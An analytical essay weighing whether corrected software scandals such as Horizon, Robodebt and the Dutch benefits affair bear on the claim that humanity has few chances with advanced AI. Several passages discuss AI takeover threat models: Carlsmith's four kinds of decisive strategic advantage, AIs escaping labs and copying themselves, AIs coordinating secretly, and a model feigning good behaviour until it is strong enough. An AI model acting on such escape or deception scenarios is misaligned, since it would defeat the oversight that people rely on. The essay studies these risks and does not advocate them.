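*1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (The Justice Gap, 2026) reports that Parliament's business committee examined the redress system in early 2026 and found that fixed-sum offers took 143 days on average, against a target of 30. Claims needing full assessment took 450 days. Another 174 people had not answered letters asking about convictions that the new law might have quashed, and a lawyer for claimants suggested that many could not face the letters. Fujitsu had acknowledged a moral obligation to contribute to a bill of about £2 billion but had paid nothing. *Ministers must clear Horizon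 shortfall claims by end of the year* (Morning Star, 2026) reports that the committee was still pressing the company for an interim payment in June. The scheme for people with quashed convictions will stay open to new claims until 31 July 2027.

According to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*, Australia's A$2.4 billion includes A$1.76 billion in debts that the government cancelled or refunded. Refunds made up about A$746 million of that, on the Royal Commission's figures, and the remaining billion or so is money the government had no right to demand and stopped demanding. Compensation in the ordinary sense comes to A$587 million, with A$112 million from the first settlement and A$475 million from the second. That would be about A$1,330 each if divided equally among 440,000 people. The 2025 settlement is the largest in Australian history,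 but it was only an agreement to pay, because the Federal Court has to approve a class-action settlement and administrators then have to work out who gets what.

The Dutch operation is the most generous per person and the most complicated. Parents receive a quarter of the amount by which the authority disadvantaged them as compensation for financial loss, plus €500 for each half-year the trouble lasted, with a minimum of €30,000. The Ministerie van Financiën's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), puts the average at about €40,400 and shows that 43,301 of the 43,753 recognised parents had received at least the minimum. But the operation's €11.6 billion comes to about €265,000 per recognised parent. The difference covers administration and other support, such as debt relief, help from town councils and schemes for the parents' children and former partners.

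It has also made many mistakes of its own. In written answers to MPs, the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the minister in charge reported that 14,805 parents, about a third of all those recognised as harmed, had first been rejected in a quick check. Courts had ordered the recovery agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a given date, and it had missed the date 14,083 times. The government has since trimmed the budget to €11.3 billion and still hopes to finish paying parents by the end of 2027. The minister called this feasible but warned that late decisions on objections, or a rush of parents asking for an individual calculation of their losses, could disrupt the plan.

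The best support in this record for the hopeful reading is that governments kept revising their redress. Britain added schemes after the 2019 settlement left claimants with too little, and it is now letting some people reopen offers they accepted. Australia paid again when new evidence emerged, and Dutch officials reversed thousands of their own refusals. Redress has been slow and often badly run, but people have been able to correct its mistakes.

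None of this money fully restores what the victims lost. *Compensation schemes are vital when the state fails*, an article by Britain's Public Service Ombudsman, accepts that compensation "can never fully undo the harm". But this is no reason to accept the few-chances premise, because a society can treat its victims badly and still have plenty of chances to build the next system better. Stopping the harmful system therefore matters more to the argument than redress does.

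### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest account of AI that fits the hopeful reading. In their sense, a "normal" technology can still be important. They expect AI to matter as electricity did and to spread the same way, over decades and with people still in control.

Their argument depends on separating the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from adoption, when organisations change how they work to use those products. Invention can be very fast while adoption stays slow. Factory owners took decades to get much benefit from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals, because regulators and users want proof that a system works.

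If that is right, there is time to correct mistakes. An AI system can do enormous harm only once people have given it a great deal of power, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people will first want to see it succeed at smaller jobs. They apply this to the thought experiment in which a powerful AI, told to make paperclips, consumes the whole world to make them. They reply that a system that took instructions so literally would have failed at minor tasks long before anybody put it in charge of anything important. They regard deception, where an AI only pretends to be safe, as a serious engineering problem that developers can work on both before and after release.

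Narayanan and Kapoor want people to control AI the way engineers already build reliable systems out of unreliable parts, by limiting what each part may do, monitoring it and adding automatic cut-offs. Safety would then not depend on the AI having the right aims. They mainly advise governments to build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose plans to confine advanced AI to a few trusted companies, partly because those companies would become single points of failure.

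Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to become far more capable than people quite soon, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They objected, among other things, that adoption is not slow even now, because doctors, lawyers and officials use chatbots at work without waiting for institutional approval. Narayanan and Kapoor replied later that year, in a guide to their own essay, that critics were confusing individual use with adoption by organisations. Millions of people can try a chatbot within weeks, but an organisation that lets AI make its decisions has to change its rules, staffing and legal liabilities. They also stressed that a normal technology can have large and unpredictable effects, as the Industrial Revolution did.

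In a joint statement in November 2025, the two camps agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do nearly everything people can do, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. They also agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether strong AGI is close and whether people would quickly hand it power. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both, but they have not claimed that society could absorb the failure of any conceivable AI.

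The scandals support half of this view. They show resilience, since courts, regulators and elected politicians recovered from failures that nobody had planned for. But the Post Office, the Australian government and Boeing showed little caution. They gave their software serious powers almost from the start, without first checking that it was reliable in small jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that welfare offices and post offices are weakly regulated compared with hospitals, and that aviation responded to the MAX within months. But the Boeing case weakens this answer, because aviation is as strict about proof as any industry, and the faulty program still passed certification. If organisations are willing to trust unproven systems that promise to save money, having time to correct mistakes depends on the damage staying limited rather than on careful adoption.

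### What a record of recoveries can show

An unbroken record of recovery is less reassuring than it looks. A society that will one day suffer an irrecoverable loss recovers from every earlier failure, so until then its record looks just like that of a society that never suffers one. The records differ only after the loss, when nobody can use the information.

The scandals help to show how likely people are to correct a failure when courts, regulators and parliaments are still working. The few-chances premise depends instead on how likely a failure is to put those institutions out of action. Suppose institutions eventually correct every failure that leaves them intact, but one serious AI failure in twenty disables them. People would then see, on average, nineteen corrections for every disaster, yet after ten serious failures there would be about a 40% chance that a disaster had already happened.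 Nobody knows whether one in twenty is anywhere near right, and the four scandals cannot help to estimate the rate because none of them threatened the institutions that made the corrections.

An opponent of the premise needs a reason to think that people will still be able to correct AI failures, and past corrections do not provide one. Slow adoption would, because if AI gains power gradually, the early failures will be small and people can learn from them before they face one they cannot correct. That argument needs evidence about AI and how organisations adopt it.

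The people running the software resisted correction, though the software itself did not. They were intelligent, well funded and sometimes dishonest. They misled an ombudsman and kept documents from parliament, but the people seeking correction still succeeded. This is evidence that deceit alone does not always prevent correction, at least when the deceivers are about as capable as the people checking on them.

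Eventual correction is much weaker evidence about an opponent that could do more than deceive. The Post Office could hire expensive lawyers and ask a judge to remove himself, but when he refused, it had to continue the trial before him.

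## Which versions of the premise the scandals can test

People who say that humanity has few chances with AI mean different things. Some mean that a bad enough failure would be final. Others stress that smaller failures will not teach people enough to prevent a final one, or that institutions will ignore the lessons. The four scandals are good evidence on whether institutions ignore lessons, poor evidence on whether smaller failures teach enough, and almost no evidence on whether a failure would be final.

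### One chance for a whole project

Yudkowsky acknowledged in his 2022 list that people can gather plenty of information from weaker systems before the first critical try, but some readers took him to mean that nobody could learn anything useful until it was too late. He answers them in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, explaining that the project as a whole gets only one chance. Similarly, France could withstand losing some of its clashes with German soldiers in 1940, but not losing the campaign.

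His best example is the Viking 1 lander, because its engineers had planned for mistakes. Nobody could repair the lander by hand on Mars, but radio updates let engineers change how it worked even after six years on the surface. NASA lost it when a software update disabled its antenna. That update was itself a repair, meant to stop an ageing battery from discharging below a minimum voltage. Engineers worked out where the antenna might be pointing and tried to reach the lander, but they never succeeded.

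Yudkowsky argues that the radio link never made the lander accessible. Software updates cannot fix many kinds of fault, and a fault in the updating system itself left the engineers as helpless as if they had built no link. He compares the link to an aeroplane's wings, which keep the plane in the air without making it any lighter.

In the four scandals, courts, parliaments and regulators played the role of the radio link, the means of correcting a fault, and the faulty software never disabled them. The scandals therefore show that correction can work when the fault lies elsewhere. They don't show what happens when a fault hits the means of correction itself, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky.

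He also argues that careful preparation can fall short. NASA lost another spacecraft, Mars Observer, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Its engineers had the experience of earlier probes, understood the physics and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and that knowledge got the probe most of the way. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour, which built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted. No chamber on Earth could have reproduced those eleven months exactly.

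Yudkowsky thinks the step from AI that could not kill everyone to AI that could is much larger than the step from testing equipment in a vacuum chamber to using it in space. People can only experiment safely on an AI too weak to kill everyone, and an AI that reasons well may know it is too weak and behave well until it is stronger. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether they can be trusted with a billion, because a sensible thief would return the ten to get the billion.

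This version of the premise allows for any number of corrected scandals like Horizon, so a critic cannot refute Yudkowsky by listing failures that people survived. Because it fits any outcome for ordinary software, his supporters cannot cite these scandals as evidence for it either, however serious they were.

### Whether small failures teach enough

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AI systems could take power from people abruptly and permanently. He also agrees that alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend, has to work on the critical try. But he accuses Yudkowsky of wrongly inferring from this that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then.

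Christiano expects people to learn a lot. Researchers can build small models that go wrong in revealing ways and set standards for understanding an AI's inner workings that current methods do not yet meet. He also expects developers to keep training AI as its abilities gradually grow, so that no system's good behaviour has to survive one enormous jump.

Christiano worries about what developers will do with the lessons. Engineers usually solve problems because the product won't work otherwise. He thinks companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI without solving alignment, in which case nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He concludes that having a critical try makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one.

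The scandals support this version better than any other. Horizon worked well enough for the Post Office to run a national network on it, and Robodebt produced the debts the government had asked for. The errors in both systems harmed people whom those organisations distrusted. Boeing's aircraft was profitable until two of them crashed. If a developer's AI were useful every day and dangerous only in circumstances that had not yet arisen, the developer would be under even less pressure to fix it, because there would be no victims to complain.

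The scandals provide much less evidence on the scientific half of the dispute, which is about how far lessons carry from weak AI to strong AI. Sam Marks, a researcher who commented on Yudkowsky's essay, described the disagreement as one of degree. He thinks each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, so there will be critical tries. People can lower that probability by using weaker AI to study alignment, strengthen the world's defences and do as much useful research as possible. How far they lower it depends on how long they have, how well they use the time and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks expects the effect to be substantial. Yudkowsky's defenders in the same discussion replied that he had never denied that people would learn something, but what they learn may still not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

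*reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for optimism based on how companies build AI. Developers only need their methods to keep working from each model to the next, so the methods that controlled GPT-3 do not need to work on GPT-5.4, a model several generations later. One commenter objected that this stops being reassuring once a model can work against its testers, who are then relying on it to do nothing drastic before they have updated their defences.

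No inquiry into Horizon can settle that argument. The Post Office's software did not become more capable from year to year, so a fault that somebody understood in 2003 was still worth knowing about in 2013. The scandals do show that an institution may fail to learn even when the lesson stays useful for a decade, which is a reason for caution about plans that need institutions to learn within months.

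### Four ways to lose control

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith describes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, any of which could make a try critical. Once AI systems have one, people can no longer rely on the systems being unable to take over, and depend on them choosing not to.

| Kind of advantage | What would be enough for people to lose control | How people might avoid it |
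|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries to take over and needs no help from other AIs | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
| Coordinated | A group of AIs, able to work together, tries to take over | Depend less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and prevent them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlated | Many AIs seek power separately within a short period | Hard to avoid, because the AIs do not need to be in contact |
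| Long-term correlated | Many AIs seek power separately over a long period | Notice and deal with each attempt before too many build up |

The scandals have no direct bearing on whether one AI could gain a unilateral advantage, meaning the ability to overpower everybody else. That depends on what the AI can do and how the rest of the world can respond, and Horizon had no ability to take power. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent any AI from ever reaching this position and should try, for example by spreading AI-driven power widely and improving defences as fast as attacks improve.

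The scandals also don't bear directly on a coordinated advantage, since none of the four systems had other AIs to coordinate with. Carlsmith considers this kind harder to prevent because the obvious defence against a powerful AI is another powerful AI. A company might need one to monitor an assistant whose behaviour its staff cannot follow, and a country might need one to fight off an AI hacker. Each defence gives AI systems more power, until together they could take over if they agreed to. Preventing them from communicating secretly might stop them from agreeing, though he doubts this would work against very advanced systems.

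The nearest parallel in the scandals is an overseer, such as the Australian Ombudsman, that relied on information from the body it was checking. That is a reason to design checks between AIs carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether the AIs would cooperate against people.

In a short-term correlated advantage, something prompts many AIs to act at about the same time without planning together. Carlsmith suggests that a war or a natural disaster could make success look more likely to all of them at once, and that one AI's visible attempt might persuade others to join in before people restored order. The scandals cannot show how likely this is, but they offer a rough comparison for how quickly people might respond. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX 135 days after its first crash and three days after its second. If people had a week to respond to the AIs, they would have to start out as convinced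 of the danger as regulators were after the second crash.

Software without goals is most useful as evidence about long-term correlated advantages. Carlsmith imagines an AI that escapes from a laboratory, copies itself onto computers in one country and starts gathering power there. Later a different AI does the same in another country, perhaps without knowing about the first. Neither is a disaster alone, but people could lose control if enough attempts built up. He thinks this kind of advantage is easier to avoid than the short-term kind, because people have longer to notice each attempt and recover from it. If the two escapes come six months apart instead of a few days, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins.

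That depends on how fast people respond. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI escapes every six months and people take as long to deal with each escape as institutions took to deal with the scandals. At the speed of the 737 MAX response, they would usually finish with one escape before the next. At Robodebt's speed, a little over four years, they would have nearly nine unresolved escapes at any time, and at Horizon's they would have 26. Governments would probably treat a runaway AI as more urgent than a shortfall in a branch account, but the AI, unlike the shortfall, could copy itself while officials argued about it.

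People also have to realise that scattered incidents have a common cause, and the Horizon case is discouraging in this respect. After ending Julie Wolstenholme's contract to run the branch at Cleveleys in Lancashire, the Post Office sued her in 2001 to recover its equipment. She countersued and raised doubts about Horizon. Jason Coyne, a computer expert acting for both sides, reported in 2003 that the technology in the branch was clearly defective and that she could not have caused most of the errors in the fault logs. Flinders reports in *IT expert who helped expose Post Office scandal offers to investigate* that the Post Office tried to make Coyne change his mind, then paid Wolstenholme to settle and made her sign a confidentiality agreement.

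One branch's fault report could have prompted an investigation of every branch, but the Post Office kept it from other sub-postmasters and went on prosecuting people for another ten years. Coyne gave evidence on Horizon again in the High Court case that ended in 2019, and most of the bugs that the later public inquiry discussed came from his reports for that case.

This is evidence for the pessimist, and it points to a weakness in Carlsmith's most hopeful case. A long time window helps only if somebody can connect the incidents, and organisations have reasons to settle each one quietly. An AI company might well prefer to say nothing about an attempted escape by one of its models. How much concealment matters would depend on the rules for reporting such incidents, and no rule required the Post Office to publish Coyne's report.

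### How far the evidence should move a belief

A corrected scandal is evidence against the few-chances premise only to the extent that the correction would have been more likely if the premise were false than if it were true.

Suppose someone thinks the premise is as likely to be true as false. Suppose also that institutions would eventually correct four scandals like these 95% of the time if humanity has few chances with AI, and 99% of the time if it has many. All the numbers in this example are invented. In 100 worlds of each kind, people would correct all four scandals in 95 of the few-chances worlds and 99 of the many-chances worlds. The few-chances worlds are 95 of those 194, or about 49%, so the person's belief in the premise falls from 50% to 49%.

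The two likelihoods are close because Yudkowsky's version of the premise implies almost nothing about accounting software. It concerns AI that could outmatch the institutions, which Horizon could not do. I expect the likelihoods to differ slightly, since institutions that are bad at correcting ordinary software are probably a little worse at handling AI too.

Someone might instead believe that humanity has few chances *because* organisations hardly ever give up software they have invested in. That person should have expected most such scandals to go on indefinitely, and might have put the chance of all four ending in correction at 30%. The same record would then lower that belief from 50% to about 23%.

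| Reason for believing in few chances | What people observe | Likelihood with few chances | Likelihood with many chances | Belief afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will outmatch institutions | All four scandals corrected | 95% | 99% | 49% |
| Institutions seldom give up faulty software | All four scandals corrected | 30% | 99% | 23% |
| AI will outmatch institutions | At least one never corrected | 5% | 1% | 83% |

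The last row of the table uses the same assumptions as the first, but there a single scandal that institutions never corrected would raise belief in the premise to 83%. Such a scandal is rare whether or not the premise is true, but it is five times as likely if the premise is true. Corrected scandals are therefore weak evidence, and an uncorrected one would be much more informative.

More corrected scandals would lower the belief, but slowly. If they were independent and each had the likelihoods in the first row, it would take seventeen of them to bring the belief down to a third. The real scandals are less independent than that. Three of the four involved a public body that suspected ordinary people of cheating it, so the third is weaker evidence than the first.

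The same calculation applies to the delays, which the pessimistic reading relies on. Perhaps delays of several years are 60% likely in a world with few chances and 50% likely in one with many. Seeing them would then raise a 50% belief that humanity gets few chances to about 55%. A reader may prefer other numbers, but to justify a big change from either the delays or the corrections, they would have to explain why a welfare department's behaviour depends so heavily on whether humanity could survive a failure of advanced AI.

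### Capture and the failures nobody counted

Even these small changes wrongly assume that the four scandals are a fair sample. People can only study failures that somebody discovered, and Horizon's predecessor shows how much that leaves out.

Before Horizon, some sub-postmasters did their accounts on Capture, a program the Post Office had written for ordinary personal computers. Some users called it a glorified spreadsheet. Flinders, in *Investigation finds 'reasonable likelihood' Post Office Capture software caused accounting losses*, gives an estimate of 1,500 to 2,000 users and says it was introduced in 1993. Lloyd, in the Press Association report *Post Office scandal*, says some branches used it from 1992 to 2000.

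Narinder Aujla ran a Post Office branch in Dudley. About a year after he got Capture, his balance sheets stopped adding up, and at first he covered the gaps with his own money. When they grew too large, the Post Office helpline told him to carry the loss over to the next week, but it grew each time. Auditors found £10,000 missing in the autumn of 1996. A court convicted him of theft in March 1998 and sent him to prison for four months, and after his release the Post Office made him repay the £10,000 in instalments. This account comes from the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), an independent body that can send convictions to the Court of Appeal.

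In 1997 solicitors for another sub-postmaster, Patricia Owen, had already commissioned a report from a computing consultancy, which listed several faults in the program that a user would not necessarily have noticed. Little came of the report until January 2024, when the ITV drama about Horizon prompted former sub-postmasters to describe similar trouble with the earlier program. Kevan Jones, then an MP, visited a man he thought was a Horizon victim and realised from the dates that another system must have been at fault. He and other campaigners pressed the government for three months before it hired the investigators Kroll.

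In September 2024 Kroll reported a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture had created shortfalls for which the Post Office blamed its users. It did not decide whether any conviction was unsafe. Computer Weekly's *Late evidence in Post Office Capture investigation could not be reviewed* reports that Kroll received the results of searches through old Post Office data only on the day it presented its draft, too late to review them. The government says it later paid Kroll to review the extra material and that the findings did not change.

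Capture weakens the claim that institutions eventually corrected every failure. The harm from the program stopped by about 2000 only because Horizon replaced it, and Horizon made the same kind of error. The government opened a redress scheme in October 2025 and had paid just over £9 million by the end of September 2026. The convictions remain. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends 'inappropriate and harmful' position on Capture appeals* reports that the Post Office said in May 2026 it would contest all three appeals then before the court, although its chairman had told MPs in January that he favoured a law to overturn such convictions together. He explained that the Post Office, as the original prosecutor, still had to follow the rules of the courts.

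One of those three appeals involved a third system, the Automatic Payment Terminal, rather than Capture or Horizon. The CCRC was then reviewing about 30 more prosecutions that had relied on software older than Horizon, and it has since sent Aujla's case to the Court of Appeal as well. In October 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced that an independent investigator would look into other programs that branches had used before Horizon, as a committee of MPs had recommended. A historian counting the Post Office's faulty systems in 2023 would probably have found one. By the summer of 2026 there were at least two, with a third in dispute, and the government did not know how many more to expect.

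Capture also supports the hopeful reading, since exposing one failure led people to another. But it took a television drama about Horizon, a quarter of a century late, and by then some of those affected had died, including Owen, whose appeal is posthumous. It seems unlikely that every organisation with a similar failure in its past will have it exposed.

Missing cases make institutions look better at correcting failures than they are. Suppose organisations run ten badly faulty systems, and outsiders expose four of them and force corrections. Anyone studying the known scandals would find that all four were corrected, when the true figure is four out of ten. In the extreme case, a failure enters the record only once somebody has forced the organisation to admit it. People would then be equally likely to find corrected scandals whether or not humanity had few chances with AI, so the belief would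 stay at exactly 50%. An uncorrected failure, which on the invented numbers would be far stronger evidence than all the rest, is the kind most likely to be missing.

The sample is also skewed in the other direction. If a council notices that its new software is overcharging people and switches it off within a week, the fault is unlikely to lead to a public inquiry or a book. Scandals become famous partly because institutions were slow to act, so thirteen years is a poor guide to how long a typical fault lasts. Optimists who cite the corrections and pessimists who cite the delays are both relying on cases that became famous.

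The problem is worse for the failures that the few-chances premise is about, and no investigator can correct it. Yudkowsky notes in his essay that people can read about Mars Observer because losing it did not kill their parents. When one country suffers an irrecoverable loss, historians elsewhere can record it. If AI systems permanently disempowered humanity but left people alive, the survivors might keep a record, though they could do nothing with it. After an extinction, nobody would be left to record what happened.

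## How harm grows when a faulty system reaches more people

A fault in Horizon could hurt only people who worked in post offices, and Robodebt could hurt only people who had claimed benefits in Australia. If organisations all over the world come to rely on the same AI model, a fault in it could hurt many more. That might only add victims, or it might turn a harm that societies can recover from into one that they cannot. Only the second would support the few-chances premise, and a simple model helps to tell them apart:

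people harmed = people reached per year × error rate × correction time

The people reached are those the system makes decisions about. The error rate is the share of those decisions that are wrong and harmful. The correction time runs, as before, from the first harm until the harmful operation ends.

### The model applied to Robodebt

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), which approved the first class-action settlement, contains the figures needed for the model. The class action covered about 648,000 people. The government had demanded money from some 433,000 of them based on averaged income, without a proper legal basis. Accounts that give 440,000 or more probably add the 13,000 who had paid more than they owed. Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019, or about four and a third years. It therefore reached about 150,000 people a year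 and was wrong about two-thirds of them, harming about 100,000 people a year.

The two-thirds figure is rough. Some of the 433,000 may have received too much in benefits, even though the government had no right to bill them on the evidence it used. The rate also depends on who counts as reached. If the department wrote to people who explained the discrepancy and never got a bill, counting them would lower the error rate and raise the number reached by the same factor, leaving the total unchanged.

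Automation mainly increased the number of people Robodebt reached. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Government to Pay $1.8 Billion Over Illegal Robodebt Extortion Scheme*, a law firm's blog post and therefore a weak source, gives about 20,000 interventions a year before computers sent the letters. At that pace and with the same error rate, staff would have harmed about 58,000 people over the same period.

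A system with a hundred times Robodebt's reach would harm a hundred times as many people unless somebody stopped it sooner.

| Case | People harmed per year | Correction time | People harmed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 100,000 | 4⅓ years | 433,000 |
| 100 times the reach | 10 million | 4⅓ years | 43.3 million |
| 100 times the reach, stopped 10 times faster | 10 million | About 5 months | 4.3 million |
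| 100 times the reach, stopped 100 times faster | 10 million | 16 days | 433,000 |

The case in the second row could not happen in Australia alone, which has 27.7 million people according to the Kyabram Free Press' *Budget papers reveal lasting impacts of Middle East war*. The system would have to run in several countries, because once it has harmed everybody in one country, it can only harm the same people again.

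The time in the third row is roughly how long regulators took to ground the 737 MAX. Even at that pace, the wider system would harm ten times as many people as Robodebt did. To keep the number down to Robodebt's, people would have to notice the fault, admit it and switch the system off within 16 days.

A more capable system should make fewer mistakes, but organisations would then have more reason to use it. If a developer halves the error rate and twice as many organisations buy the system, the number of victims stays the same. If the error rate falls to a tenth but the system reaches a hundred times as many people, there are ten times as many victims.

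Greater capability could shorten or lengthen the time it takes to correct a fault. Better tools might help people find faults sooner, but an organisation that had come to depend on the system would find it harder to switch off.

The model also leaves out how badly each person suffers. While the average Robodebt demand was about A$4,100, Horizon's errors sent people to prison because the Post Office used the system's figures as evidence of crime. Organisations will probably trust a more capable system with more decisions this serious.

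### What a hundredfold Robodebt would cost

After a court approved the second Robodebt settlement in June 2026, SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. A failure a hundred times as expensive would cost more than A$240 billion. The Australian Treasury's budget overview, *Resilience and reform* (2026), forecasts government spending of A$833.3 billion in 2026–27, so such a failure would cost about 29% of a year's spending. That is almost as much as the government plans to spend on health, education and defence together.

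The comparison makes redress look less affordable than it is. Most of the A$2.4 billion is cancelled or refunded debt. Only about A$660 million is new money, for compensation, legal fees and administration. A hundred times that is A$66 billion, or 8% of a year's spending.

A rich state could borrow even the larger sum. Adding A$240 billion to Australia's gross debt would raise it from 34% of national income to about 42%, which is below the 44.9% peak in official forecasts from before the 2022 election. According to the Parliamentary Budget Office's *2026-27 Medium-Term Budget Outlook* (2026), most of Australia's current debt came from its responses to the global financial crisis and COVID-19. Governments can evidently find very large sums when they think they face an emergency, though they might not see false debts as one.

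When the harm to each person is severe, a state can afford to compensate far fewer victims. Robodebt cost the government about A$5,500 per victim. The Dutch government has set aside about €265,000 for each parent it has recognised as harmed. At the Dutch rate, redress for 43.3 million people would cost about €11.5 trillion, several times what the Australian economy produces in a year. No government could pay that, so victims would have to accept much less.

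Handling the claims may be as hard as finding the money. About 125,000 people registered for the second Robodebt settlement. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the law firm running the scheme expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who want their individual losses assessed will have to wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after Robodebt ended. A hundred times as many claims would be 12.5 million. Fixed payments would be faster but would pay too little to those who lost most. The government could have an AI system assess the claims, but people whom one automated system had just harmed might well refuse to trust another.

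So a faulty scheme can become too large for redress to work while still being possible to stop. Millions of people might never get their money back, but their government could still end the scheme, and voters could still replace the government.

### When more harm becomes a different kind of harm

In the model, each additional victim adds the same amount of harm. A larger Robodebt would therefore do more harm, but no value for reach or correction time would make it irrecoverable.

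*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also distinguishes the size of a harm from its permanence. It calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population across many countries, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Robodebt would need more than 1,800 times as many victims to reach the catastrophic level by number alone. But false debts for 800 million people would be a far smaller disaster than the Black Death, which the paper cites as a catastrophe that Europe recovered from. The number of victims alone can't show whether a catastrophe is existential, because that depends on whether humanity can recover.

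The model fails when one person's loss makes another's worse. Suppose a company's software runs food deliveries and wrongly cancels 1% of them. The customers are mostly just annoyed, because they can buy food elsewhere or eat with a neighbour. If the software cancels 60%, the shops empty and the neighbours have nothing to share. Sixty times as many errors cause far more than sixty times the harm, because people were relying on other people's deliveries to make up for a missing one.

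A fault can also disable what is needed to repair it. Engineers who restore an electricity network need working telephones, and telephone networks need electricity. Batteries and neighbouring regions cover the gap in a short or local power cut, but in a long, nationwide cut each failure delays the repair of the other. Larger failures then take longer to fix, so doubling the number of people affected more than doubles the harm.

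Even these failures are usually recoverable. A blackout that lasted weeks would kill people, but survivors could rebuild the network. A loss would be irrecoverable only if it permanently removed the ability to repair, or lasted so long that too few people survived to do the work. Robodebt was nowhere near that threshold, since nobody needed its debt notices to live or govern.

Greater reach would also expose the institutions that could correct a fault to the fault itself. The High Court could judge Horizon partly because the court did not use Horizon. A model used in most of a country's offices would probably be used in its courts, newspapers and parliament as well. Judges might then take a fault more seriously because they had seen it in their own work, or they might be unable to hear a case about the model without using it.

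### McQuillan's thousand scandals

Dan McQuillan argues in the Computer Weekly article *AI will create a thousand Post Office scandals* that AI will make Horizon's harms "look like small beer". In effect, he expects all three factors in the model to get worse. He was writing when the European Union's AI Act was new.

Governments want to use AI throughout public services, so it will reach more people. Horizon's errors came from poor software testing, but McQuillan thinks AI's errors come from the way it works. A model can fail when it meets a situation unlike those in its training data, and a language model is built to produce plausible text, which may be false. Better testing would not remove the cause. Errors would also take longer to correct, because nobody can reliably explain why a model with millions of internal settings gave a particular answer, and people need to know the reasons for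 a decision to challenge it.

McQuillan's point about reasons is the strongest of these. The sub-postmasters won in 2019 partly because their experts could study Fujitsu's records of known bugs. There may be no equivalent record for a language model that wrongly identifies someone as a thief. McQuillan therefore wants English courts to reverse their presumption that computers are reliable, so that whoever relies on computer evidence has to prove it. He doubts that anyone could do this for AI.

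Testers can give an AI model the same case thousands of times, changing one detail each time, such as the claimant's nationality, and measure how often its answer changes. The sub-postmasters had no such way to test Horizon. Testing an AI model this way would not explain any single decision, but it could show a court that the system was biased or unreliable. It would work only if the organisation let outsiders test the model it actually used.

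McQuillan is less convincing on error rates because he offers no measurements. A model that sometimes invents things could still make fewer mistakes than Robodebt's income averaging, which was wrong about most of the people it billed. He also writes that Robodebt labelled 400,000 people guilty of welfare fraud, when it accused them of owing money, though many told the Federal Court of Australia that they felt branded as cheats.

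McQuillan's forecast supports the few-chances premise less than its title might suggest. A thousand Post Office scandals would be terrible, but each could still end as the first one did. He writes that the official checks "completely failed" and that such systems stop when "ordinary people" come together, after great effort and suffering. The judge who approved the first Robodebt settlement concluded instead that the class-action system works, since it had won compensation for about 394,000 people. They are describing different stages of the same scandal, because the checks failed while the scheme was running and litigation worked once people had found lawyers to bring it.

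But a thousand scandals at once would compete for the same lawyers, journalists and judges. The Robodebt lawyers worked on a no-win no-fee basis and promised to pay any government costs awarded against the claimants. The judge doubted that commercial funding would have been available, or that the case could have gone ahead without a firm willing to take those risks. Few firms could do this several times a year, so each extra scandal would probably last a little longer than the one before.

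### Many organisations using one model

The thousand scandals might not be separate, because many people or organisations can suffer at once when they rely on the same system. This is called a correlated failure. Researchers call the shared reliance "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farmers who all plant the same variety of a crop and can lose everything to one disease.

The idea in its current form comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which describes two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the applicants or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The firm that chooses second often finds that its first choice has already been hired. If it used the shared algorithm, it takes the next name on the same list, including any mistakes,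 whereas its own recruiter would have given it an independent ranking.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two firms can each do better by using the same hiring algorithm, whatever the other does, even though they would hire better people overall if both used recruiters. They compare this to a traffic paradox in which a new road can slow everybody's journey. The algorithm in their example has no bug, and the loss comes only from both firms using it.

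When employers share a faulty hiring model, its mistakes can also fall repeatedly on the same applicants. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of good candidates. If their mistakes are independent, only one good candidate in 100,000 is rejected by all five. If they use the same model and it judges each person the same way every time, one in ten is rejected by all five, even though each employer makes as many mistakes as before.

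*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) used real data to test how far systems with shared components fail the same people. Systems trained on the same data all failed the same person more often than chance would predict. When developers each adapted the same underlying model, the results were mixed and depended on how they adapted it. Organisations that share a supplier therefore won't necessarily share its mistakes, although those that use a model as they bought it would presumably share more of them.

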